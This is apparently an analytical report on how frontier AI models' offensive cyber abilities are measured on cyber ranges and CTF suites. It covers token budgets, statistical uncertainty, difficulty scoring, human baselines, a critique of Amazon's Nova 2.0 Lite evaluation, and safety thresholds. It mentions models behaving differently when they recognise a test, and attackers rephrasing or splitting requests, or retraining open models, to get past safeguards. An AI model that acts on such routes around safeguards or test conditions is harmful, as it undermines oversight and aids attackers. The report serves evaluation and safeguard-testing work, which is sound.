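It is better to publish both the average success rate and the share of tasks solved at least once, because the gap between them shows how concentrated the successes are on the same tasks. In the AgentCyberRange tests by Liu and colleagues, the best system succeeded on 31.7% of network tasks on average, and on 43.9% at least once in three attempts. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been 1 − (1 − 0.317)³, or 68%. It was much lower, so the system must have succeeded repeatedly on some tasks and failed all three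 attempts on many others.

### SOLVE's difficulty ratings

Solving a hard task is stronger evidence of capability than solving an easy one, so evaluators also need a measure of difficulty. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* describes a system for rating a task's difficulty without asking people to attempt it. The company wants to report, for example, that a model consistently solves tasks at level 3, struggles at level 5 and can't solve any at level 7.

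Someone who knows the solution rates the task on 11 points, which fall into four groups:

| Component | What the scorer rates |
|---|---|
| Code analysis | How readable, complex and long the code is, and how much of it is open to attack |
| Vulnerability discovery | How complicated the weakness is, how many kinds of bug it involves, and whether it lies in one place or depends on several programs or machines |
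| Exploit development | How hard the attack is to write, how many techniques it needs, and how complicated it is to deliver |
| Expert knowledge | How much specialist knowledge it takes, for example of cryptography |

Each component gets a score from 0 to 10. A formula combines these into an overall score close to that of the hardest component. Irregular calls scores below 4 easy, 4 to 6.9 medium, 7 to 8.9 hard, and 9 or above expert.

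Irregular checked SOLVE against 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian competition in which 1,424 teams solved at least one challenge. The scores accounted for 83% of the variation in how many teams solved each challenge and 72% of the variation in how quickly the first team solved it (both on logarithmic scales). That is a good result for a scoring system that doesn't need a competition, but Irregular chose the challenges itself, and 16 is a small sample.

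Irregular acknowledges that two experts using SOLVE may rate the same task differently, and that nobody can rate a vulnerability they don't yet know about. The published version also covers only tasks where the attacker can see the code. It excludes simulated attacks on networks, so it can't rate a cyber range.

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* extends the system to whole attacks. It keeps vulnerability research and exploit development, and adds reconnaissance, avoiding detection, social engineering (manipulating people) and planning. The scorer divides the attack into steps and rates each on every capability except planning, which gets one rating for the whole attack. If *c*₁ to *c*₅ are the ratings for one step, then

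step score = ln(e^*c*₁ + … + e^*c*₅ − 4).

The hardest capability dominates. A step rated 3.0 on two capabilities and 0 on the rest scores 3.7, not 6.0. A similar formula combines the scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ of all *n* steps:

total score = planning ÷ 5 + ln(e^*s*₁ + … + e^*s*ₙ − (*n* − 1)).

Many easy steps can therefore add up to a difficult attack. In Irregular's worked example, based on the methods of a Russian espionage group, the hardest of ten steps scores 3.4 (easy), but the whole attack scores 5.4 (medium). By the same formula, an attack with 32 steps that each score 3.0 would get 6.4 before planning is counted and up to 8.4 after, which is hard. The total may overstate how hard a long attack is for AI. A long attack offers more chances to fail, but much of the difficulty for people is tedium, which affects a model less.

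Irregular recommends publishing the scores for each step beside the total. An earlier edition of *Introducing SOLVE+*, which the company shared only with selected partners, warned that the single score "may be misleading". Both versions of SOLVE rate difficulty for people, which can differ from difficulty for models, as the FrontierCyber results showed.

### How the token budget changes the score

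In 2024, Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* treated the number of runs and the limit on messages as outside the design of an evaluation. That choice is harder to defend now, because the budget can determine whether a model succeeds at all.

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59%, with no plateau. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount of progress. A 59% gain would take Claude Opus 4.6 from its average of 9.8 steps on The Last Ones to 15.6, close to the 16 AISI later reported at the larger budget.

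The budget matters even more if the score counts only completed attacks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished The Last Ones with a budget under 30 million tokens. An evaluator who split 100 million tokens into ten runs of 10 million would probably have seen no completions, even from a model that could finish in one long run.

The finding of no plateau covers models released up to February 2026. In June, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reported that three of five models were still improving on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score, and the newer version of Mythos Preview at a high one. The paper defines levelling off so strictly that, with five runs per model, one extra step in one run during the second half of the budget would count as continued improvement.

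Larger token budgets cost more, so AISI and Irregular suggest calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all the runs divided by the number that succeeded. It is high when the budget is too small for most runs to finish, and falls as larger budgets let more of them succeed. Eventually it rises again, because the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for estimating what an attacker would spend, but testing the most a model can do may require a larger one. AISI found that about 8% of its tasks were solved only when it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

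AISI's time horizons, the lengths of task that models complete with 80% reliability, also depend on the token budget. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* used a limit of only 2.5 million tokens per task, partly because without it the best models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

Two months later, AISI estimated that raising the token budget to 50 million increased the best models' time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The longest task in the suite had been 12 hours, so unless AISI had added longer ones, the new estimate exceeds the length of any task it had tested. Progress also looked about 60% faster at the larger budget. A buyer therefore needs to know which budget a time horizon or doubling time assumes.

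### What the joint testing exercise found

Other settings may matter less. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes work by a network of public AI institutes, meant to improve testing methods, not to rank models. For the cyber part, AISI, the European Union's AI Office and Australia tested two unnamed open models on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 easier tasks. They changed one setting at a time and usually ran ten attempts per task.

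The choice of benchmark had the largest effect. In one set of tests, the better model succeeded in about 68% of attempts on Intercode but only 11% on Cybench. Rewording the instructions made no significant difference. Higher temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, worsened one model's results but not the other's.

Removing a programming tool had no significant effect on success in the main analysis, because the models usually found another way to run their programs. But without the Python tool, they used 13 and 120 times as many tokens on Intercode, an increase that a success rate alone would not show.

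The models gained little from budgets above 1 million tokens, which seems to contradict AISI's results. This is probably because they were weaker models attempting shorter tasks. One of them ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, yet doubling its budget from 2.5 million to 5 million barely helped. The evaluator therefore has to try a larger budget and see whether the score rises, because hitting the limit doesn't prove that the limit was too low.

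The exercise also found that the uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts per task and then levelled off. Five runs may still be too few for a cyber range, because a range is a single task and the exercise averaged its results over 40 or 79 tasks. If a model finishes a range in three of five runs, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%.

Buyers should ask for results at several budgets, the number of runs, and which harness was used. Booz Allen argues that the harness can matter as much as the model. Buyers should also ask what feedback the model received. In AISI's tests, the models learned whether they had completed the task, and Hack The Box's flag checker gives similar help.

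### How much ten runs can prove

A 95% confidence interval shows how far a result might be from the true success rate because of chance. The Clopper–Pearson method used here produces intervals that contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. For three successes in ten runs, the lower end is the success rate at which three or more successes would happen 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would.

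| Model and range | Runs finished | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones, first report | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones, later report | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
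| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

These intervals are wide enough to make many comparisons unreliable. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported two completions for GPT-5.5 and three for Mythos Preview. AISI's post in May listed three for GPT-5.5 without explaining the change. Each model had only ten runs, so neither count for GPT-5.5 shows which model was better.

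Uncertainty about the success rate also makes the cost per success uncertain. At $10 per run, three successes in ten runs would mean about $33 per success, but the interval for the success rate gives a range of about $15 to $150.

Mythos Preview's improvement from 3 of 10 runs to 6 of 10 is weak evidence of a real increase in its success rate. If the true rates were equal, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 37% of the time (two-sided Fisher test, *p* ≈ 0.37). An evaluator would need between 40 and 50 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real increase from 30% to 60%.

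AISI's second result came from a newer version of the model, which, according to The Decoder, Anthropic also gave to its partners. The range, the number of runs and the limit of 100 million tokens were the same, but AISI didn't say in either post whether the harness and instructions were identical. The newer version was probably better, since it also finished Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had failed to do. The completion counts for The Last Ones are only weak evidence of that improvement.

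A score of zero is uncertain too. Claude Opus 4.6 didn't finish The Last Ones in any of its ten runs. A model with a true success rate *p* fails ten times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 26%, so ten failures give a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 26% on the true rate. At that rate, an attacker who could make several attempts might well succeed. It would take 59 failures in a row to bring the bound down to 5%.

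Some differences between models are too large to attribute to chance. GPT-6.2 Astra finished Zero Energy in all 12 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had made only three attempts, a split this complete would happen by chance about once in 455 times.

The evaluator must also decide how to score interrupted runs. GPT-6 Astra had one interrupted run on Zero Energy. Excluding it gives 11 successes in 11 runs and an interval of 72% to 100%, while counting it as a failure gives 11 in 12 and an interval of 62% to almost 100%. Excluding the run is reasonable because a technical fault unrelated to the model interrupted it, but the evaluator should report the exclusion, as AISI did by referring to "every completed run".

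All these calculations assume that the runs were independent. They wouldn't work for AISI's July test, where agents used accounts and messages that earlier agents had left online.

More runs also narrow the interval only for the range they were done on. A thousand runs on The Last Ones would measure a model's success rate there to within about three percentage points, but would still test only one network. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, AI attackers' success varied from 41% to 100% across several groups of undefended ranges, including Hack The Box's Pro Labs. An evaluator limited to 30 runs will usually learn more about a model's general ability from five runs on each of six ranges than from 30 on one.

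### Comparing models with people

Expressing scores in human working hours makes them easier to understand, but the hours are often estimates. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks in its narrow cyber suite and used experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. These six matter most for scoring the best models, which already solve nearly all the shorter tasks.

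Competitions provide real solve times, and Cybench uses the time until the first team solved a challenge. But Irregular points out that teams choose which challenges to attempt first, may be asleep when one appears, and sometimes spend hours waiting for a program to finish. Different competitions also attract teams of different ability, so their times aren't equivalent.

The Last Ones shows how uncertain estimates of human completion time can be. AISI's original study estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours to complete the whole range, but its posts from April onwards give a figure of about 20 hours. The posts don't explain the change. A switch from experts to less skilled people doesn't account for it, because the July post also refers to an expert.

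The difference between 14 and 20 hours is large enough to affect conclusions, since it equals about two and a half months of progress if task lengths double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February. Readers also can't safely update the older estimate for the first 22 steps, because AISI hasn't said which steps account for the extra time. Until it does, the number of steps and completed runs is a better basis for comparing models than human hours.

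Hack The Box compares models with people more directly, but its figures are easy to misread. Its August 2026 report combined results from two contests. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the direct comparison between human and AI-assisted teams came from NeuroGrid, in November 2025. Across the whole field, AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human teams. Among the top 5% of teams, that ratio fell to 1.69, although the best AI-assisted teams worked three to four times faster. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI-assisted team solved 32.

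That last result is weaker evidence for human superiority than the headline suggests. NeuroGrid had 958 human teams and 120 AI-assisted ones, so if the two groups had been equally good, the best team would still have been human about 89% of the time. The figure for the top 5% is also uncertain, because it includes only about six AI-assisted teams if Hack The Box selected the top teams from each group separately.

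In the other contest, the 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, teams could register accounts for their AI agents, which showed who was using them. Of the top 25 teams, 17 registered agent accounts. The agent accounts made up 2.7% of all accounts and submitted 4.2% of the flags. The typical solve came after 13.8 hours, compared with 26 in 2024, but the challenges, participants and tools had all changed.

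Both contests included only teams that chose to enter, and Hack The Box did not randomly assign who used AI. *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* (Woollacott, 2026) quotes the company's acknowledgement: "The findings do not establish that AI caused teams to perform better."

These results are useful to an employer deciding whether to give its security staff AI tools, but they are a poor human baseline for a model working alone on a different network. A buyer would get a better baseline by paying several experts to attempt the same range as the model, from the same starting point, and publishing each person's time and progress. A handful of experts would give only a rough estimate, but they would be doing the same task as the model.

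## Deciding what a range result proves about a safety threshold

Capability thresholds describe what people could do with a model, while a range score measures how far the model got on one simulated network. A developer therefore can't decide from the score alone whether it may release the model, even if the score has a sound margin of error. The decision also requires an argument with several steps linking the score to the threshold, and a mistake in any step can make an accurate score misleading.

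### From a threat to a task

In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) set out the steps in the order they think a test designer should take them. They wrote it at Pattern Labs (now Irregular), so it is also a vendor's account of how to do its own job well.

1. Name the decision that the test will inform.
2. Describe the threat, including who would attack what.
3. Pick the abilities that would make a critical difference to that attacker.
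4. Set the level at which each ability becomes dangerous.
5. Design tasks that measure whether a model has reached that level.

After the test, the evaluator has to reason backward from the score to the ability, and from the ability to the threat.

Gekker and colleagues give the example of a decision maker who must allow or refuse a model's release and fears that it would help ordinary software developers attack critical infrastructure. The decision maker cares only about the coming year and about people who already work at the target. Such an insider can already program and knows the place, so many abilities do not need testing. The insider lacks the skill to move from machine to machine without setting off alarms, so the test should cover that skill. Gekker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at code that spreads through the network and causes damage in 10% of attempts.

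They don't explain why the figure is 10% and not 5% or 20%. But a number like this is much easier to test than "significant help", and a buyer can use it to work out how many runs to order. A model with a true success rate of exactly 10% would fail ten runs in a row about 35% of the time. It would take 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

Gekker and colleagues also want experts to agree on what counts as crossing a threshold while they design the test, so they don't argue about it after seeing the results. The published thresholds make this difficult. The Frontier Model Forum admits that developers haven't agreed on what "significant" help to an attacker means, and that they agree little on best practice in security. Two reviewers could therefore accept the same score but disagree about whether it crosses the threshold.

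A buyer can reduce this problem by writing down beforehand what it would do after each possible result. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), calls a version of this "preregistration", in which evaluators approve the experiments and even a draft of the report before they get the model. The network's ten members include AISI and its American counterpart. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the French member, INESIA, advises evaluators with little money to ask first which results would change the next step. A developer that would release its model whatever the result doesn't need the range to make that decision.

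### What success and failure show

A success is easier to interpret than a failure. When a model completes a task, its testers know it can do at least that much, provided it didn't remember the answer or take a shortcut. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) calls this a lower bound on the model's capabilities. The paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, adds that it is unclear how far an ability shown in one setting carries over to another. If a model finishes a range, its testers know it can take over that range, but they still have to argue that real networks are similar enough for it to take over those too.

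What a failure proves is more contentious. Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can't establish an upper bound on a model's abilities, because nobody can tell whether the testers drew out its full ability. They cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of one kind of memory error. With a better harness, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. They conclude that a failed test is not, on its own, strong evidence that a model lacks an ability.

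That seems too pessimistic as a general rule, because some tests are much harder than others to fail by accident. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to have a dangerous ability or to lack it, and that a model without the ability always fails the test. If a model with the ability would fail with probability *f*, then after one failure the chance that this model has the ability is

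*f* ÷ (1 + *f*).

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is capable, and that an incapable model would always fail the range. If a capable model would fail only 10% of the time, one failure lowers the chance that the model is capable to 9%. If a capable model would fail 70% of the time, one failure lowers it only to 41%, so the evaluator learns very little.

Nobody can measure *f* exactly, but evaluators know many things that raise it. A filter may block the attack, the token budget may run out, the harness may be clumsy, or the task may have no solution. NAAIMES adds that a provider may be running a degraded version of the model, for example because of a wrong setting, and recommends comparing early results with others' published scores. The model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. More runs don't help with a fault that affects all of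 them, since a filter that blocks an attack once will probably block it again.

A good test includes evidence that a capable model could have passed. If the model solves the easy tasks in a suite and fails the hard ones, at least the tools and connections were working. It also helps if another model finishes the range under the same conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy became more informative once the Astra models showed that the range was solvable, though more time or tokens might still have helped Sol.

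The variety of challenges matters too. Gekker and colleagues ask how to assemble enough similar challenges that a model which failed them all would very probably fail others of the same type. They don't have a formula, but they recommend covering different kinds of weakness and settings, with enough overlap to tell whether a model was just lucky or unlucky. A single range can't provide that, however large it is, and a model that gets stuck at its third machine may never reach the part that tests the dangerous ability.

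Barnett and Thiergart accept that testing for misuse by people could work in principle, even if evaluators don't discover everything a model could do, as long as they are better than the attackers at getting dangerous behaviour out of it. Access to a version without safeguards helps with this, provided attackers can't steal that version. An evaluator might reasonably claim to have outdone an amateur, but the claim is much less believable about a government's hackers, who may have more money and expertise.

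### Amazon's evaluation of Nova 2.0 Lite

Amazon has published its cyber threshold and a report on how it used Hack The Box environments to test Nova 2.0 Lite against that threshold, so readers can follow one commercial test through most of the steps.

The threshold comes from Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*. A model reaches it by giving a moderately skilled person enough help, beyond what public research and tools already offer, to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. The framework's example is someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations. Amazon promises to test the limits of a model's abilities with "maximal capability evaluations", and then to test the model's safeguards separately. It won't release a model that has reached the threshold until it has put appropriate safeguards in place.

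*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in January, after the model's general release. It describes the threshold in two ways. In the first description, the person getting help is a "non-expert" and the requirement to automate the attack is missing. In the conclusion, the person is "moderately skilled" again. The difference could change whether the model meets the threshold, because a model might be very useful to someone with a degree in the subject and useless to a beginner.

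In the automated tests, which came first, the model scored above 85% on two written tests of security knowledge. It then attempted Cybench, the public set of 40 CTFs, in a guided mode that splits each challenge into smaller questions. Krishna and colleagues report a 7.5% improvement over Nova 1.0 Pro, which would be three more challenges if they mean percentage points. Most of the improvement was on easy and very easy challenges. In one harder challenge, the model identified the weakness and the memory layout but didn't produce a working attack.

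For the Hack The Box part, Amazon built its own agent and ran it on a machine in its cloud that was connected to Hack The Box's labs through a private network link. The agent first worked alone, and where it failed, the testers gave it more context about the scenario. People then worked with the model interactively to see how useful it was as a tool. A separate agent, outside the Hack The Box network, tried to write malicious software that could get past modern defences. Amazon says it chose Hack The Box partly for its private challenges, whose solutions the model could not have seen.

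This was a sensible design, because a model working alone poses a different danger from a model helping a person, and Amazon's threshold is mainly about the second. But the published result is a single paragraph, which says that the model did not cross the threshold. The only number is a "marginal improvement (within 10% of human baseline)" in testing the security of cloud systems. This probably means that people did at most 10% better with the model than without it. It could also mean that the model came within 10% of human performance, which would be much more worrying.

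A reader can't check most of what would make the finding convincing:

- how many Hack The Box challenges Amazon used, and how hard they were
- how many runs the model had, and with what token budget
- how often it succeeded alone, with extra context, and with a person
- how many people took part, and whether anyone attempted the same tasks without the model
- whether the safeguards were switched off

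The missing comparison group matters because the threshold concerns the help a model gives a person. Amazon's framework describes studies of such help as controlled trials in which one group uses the model and another works without it. The Frontier Model Forum lists the Nova 2.0 Lite report under CTF exercises and two kinds of benchmark, not as a study of that type. Meta's Hack The Box study of Llama 3 had weaknesses, but readers could see them because Meta reported how many people took part and what they did.

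Whether the model's safeguards were active matters even more. Krishna and colleagues sometimes describe the model's failures as good conduct, writing, for example, that it favoured legitimate assessment over "aggressive exploitation methods" when it met a security barrier. If the model could have continued but declined to, that is evidence about its safety training, not the limits of its ability. Amazon's previous report, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), describes the same problem explicitly. When a challenge required Nova Premier to write an attack, its safety filters blocked it, even though the model seemed to understand the technique. A test with those filters on can't be the maximal capability evaluation that Amazon promised.

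Amazon handled other risks more openly in the same report. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, an outside firm, Nemesys Insights, ran a study with nearly 800 participants. It found that the model gave meaningful help in the radiological part, and Amazon added safeguards. For AI research, METR reviewed transcripts and asked for information that would rule out a badly underpowered test. Neither organisation reviewed the cyber tests. The report's introduction says that external reviewers agreed the model was safe for public release, which could easily mislead readers about the cyber results. Hack The Box later promoted the evaluation on its blog, repeating Amazon's reasons for choosing the platform but adding no results.

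Amazon's conclusion is still probably right. Nova 2.0 Lite needed guidance on Cybench and struggled to turn weaknesses into working attacks. Contamination would have improved its results on those public tasks. A model that has trouble with planted weaknesses is unlikely to be good at finding valuable new ones in real software. But this argument relies mostly on Cybench, which anyone can download, and the commercial test as published adds little to it. Amazon could have made the test more informative by publishing a short table of runs and successes by difficulty, without revealing anything about Hack The Box's tasks.

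### What published standards ask for

Published standards ask evaluators to provide or record much of the missing information. The most demanding is the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (European Commission, 2025). Developers that sign it promise tests with "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts. Internal validity means the result is as accurate as possible within the test, for example because the sample is large enough. External validity means the result is a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. Reproducibility means others could get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

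| | Frontier Model Forum | EU Code | NAAIMES | Gekker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linking the test to a threat | Consider mapping each threat to specific tests | Model how each risk could cause harm | Define what the test measures, and why, before running it | Start from the decision and work down to the task |
| Getting the best from the model | Test before adding safeguards | Match the skill of likely attackers | Tune the set-up on tasks that won't count towards the score | Leave run limits to the wider risk assessment |
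| Judging the result | Combine several kinds of evidence | Apply the developer's own acceptance criteria | Outside its scope | Have experts agree on the threshold beforehand |
| Using other people's tasks | Gives Hack The Box as an example, without rules for buyers | Encourages sharing of test methods and infrastructure | Inspect the tasks and document their quality | Mentions public and private suites, without rules for buyers |

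All four want evaluators to connect a test to a real danger, and none treats a single high or low score as enough in every case. They give the least guidance on how much evidence is enough, which is where a buyer most needs help. The Frontier Model Forum says the field doesn't yet know which combination of evidence settles whether a model has reached a threshold. It lists abilities that would be strong signs, such as finding a previously unknown vulnerability, writing complex malicious software, and attacking a well-defended target without help. A range can test that kind of attack fairly directly. To test whether a model can find unknown vulnerabilities, evaluators need real software whose weaknesses nobody has found yet.

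Under the European Commission's code, testers should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough time to design or adapt a test, fix it, run it and analyse the results. The code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Irregular usually delivers in two or three days, and AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra for four. A ready-made suite saves most of the design time, so a shorter test isn't necessarily bad, but three days leave little time to investigate a surprising failure.

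The code also requires outside evaluators, not just the developer's own. A developer may do without them if its model is no riskier than one that has already passed, or if it has searched early and found nobody qualified. In that case it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. An evaluator that depends financially on the developer doesn't count as independent, which could exclude a vendor with one dominant customer.

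The code also bars developers from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of an outside evaluator's test runs without the evaluator's permission, which would help protect private tasks.

The code's appendix on testing doesn't deal specifically with tasks that a developer buys. For instance, it doesn't specify whether a developer that rents a range and runs the test itself has obtained an outside evaluation. Such a test is best treated as internal, because the developer still chose the tasks, the budget and the harness, and judged the result. By that standard, Amazon's use of Hack The Box was an internal test with outside material.

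The NAAIMES guidance comes closest to advice for buyers, since NAAIMES wrote it for evaluators who use existing tests. NAAIMES advises them to find out exactly what a test claims to measure and how well the evidence supports that claim, and to look at individual tasks where possible. A customer of a secret suite may not be able to do this unless its contract allows it. The guidance doesn't cover safeguard tests or studies of how much AI helps people, and it leaves AI agents mostly to other documents, although many of its practices apply to them. AISI says NAAIMES will pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

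Some of the advice is also hard to apply to a range. NAAIMES suggests using 70% to 80% of the tasks to tune the prompts and settings, and keeping the rest for the final score. Otherwise, evaluators may fit the set-up to those tasks and overestimate the model. A range is a single task, so it can't be split this way. An evaluator that wants to improve its harness needs a second range to practise on, ideally from a different builder.

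These documents have limited legal force. The EU code is voluntary, and developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission was due to begin enforcing the act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's chairs said they had written it with about 5 to 15 companies in mind.

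The US government's testing centre works with developers under voluntary agreements. Of the advanced AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, only Illinois's requires independent audits. Those audits check compliance with the law, so the auditor may not recheck a range result.

### When models solve every range

By December 2026, models had finished all three ranges for which AISI has published results. Some harder tests remained, including the "elite" challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber suite. But once a model finishes a range every time, a developer can no longer use that range to argue that the model is below a threshold. Whether the developer treats the model as having crossed the threshold then depends on how it handles uncertainty.

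Amazon's framework requires safeguards when tests "demonstrate" that a model has reached the threshold, so a weak evaluation that demonstrates nothing makes release easier. OpenAI, by contrast, restricted its own use of a model in August 2026 because it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical. OpenAI's approach is safer when developers are running out of tests, because testing badly does not reduce a developer's obligations. The drawback is that a developer may restrict a useful model that was never dangerous.

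The wording of the threshold matters as much as the burden of proof. Zero Energy tested only OpenAI's models, but comparing its result with several developers' thresholds shows how differently those developers would treat the same success. This table uses the thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum recorded in January 2026.

| Threshold | What Zero Energy supports | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
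| OpenAI, High: automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets | The models took over a protected network without help | Whether a network without defenders is hardened enough |
| OpenAI, Critical: carry out novel strategies against hardened targets, given only a broad goal | The models had only an objective and devised their own experiments and tools | Whether their strategies were novel |
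| Meta: automatically compromise a corporate-scale network that follows best practice | The models went from first access to administrative control | How they would do on a larger, fully updated network |
| Anthropic: greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | The models automated a long and difficult attack | Whether they could do damage or stay hidden |
| Amazon: help a moderately skilled person find and exploit new, valuable vulnerabilities | A user might need little skill if the model does the work | Whether the models could find such vulnerabilities in real products |

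The result is strong evidence that the models meet OpenAI's High threshold, which OpenAI had already applied to earlier models. For Critical, much depends on what "novel" means, and another successful run wouldn't settle that. A model can also reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown vulnerabilities in many well-protected real systems. A simulated company can't show that a model meets that condition, however hard the range is.

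Evaluators can build harder ranges, add defenders or test models on real software. All three are worth doing, but a range that takes five months to build won't help with a release next week. A developer whose model solves every range it was tested on should assume that the model has the ability in question unless there is separate evidence that it doesn't. The developer can then use the remaining time to check whether the safeguards would stop people from using that ability.

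Developers can still use the ranges to test safeguards, by comparing how far the model gets with its safeguards off with how far the version they plan to release gets on the same network. The Frontier Model Forum expects safeguard tests to stay useful for longer than tests of ability, which models outgrow. But developers have to keep repeating the safeguard tests, because attackers learn new ways around the protections.

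A released model's refusal to start the exercise proves little, since an attacker would rephrase the request or divide it into harmless-looking parts. Testers need to try this too, as patiently as a real attacker would. The European Commission's code requires tests of safeguards under "adversarial pressure", including attempts to train the protections away. If anyone can download the model, a good result on the protected version offers little reassurance, because users can retrain their own copies without the developer knowing.
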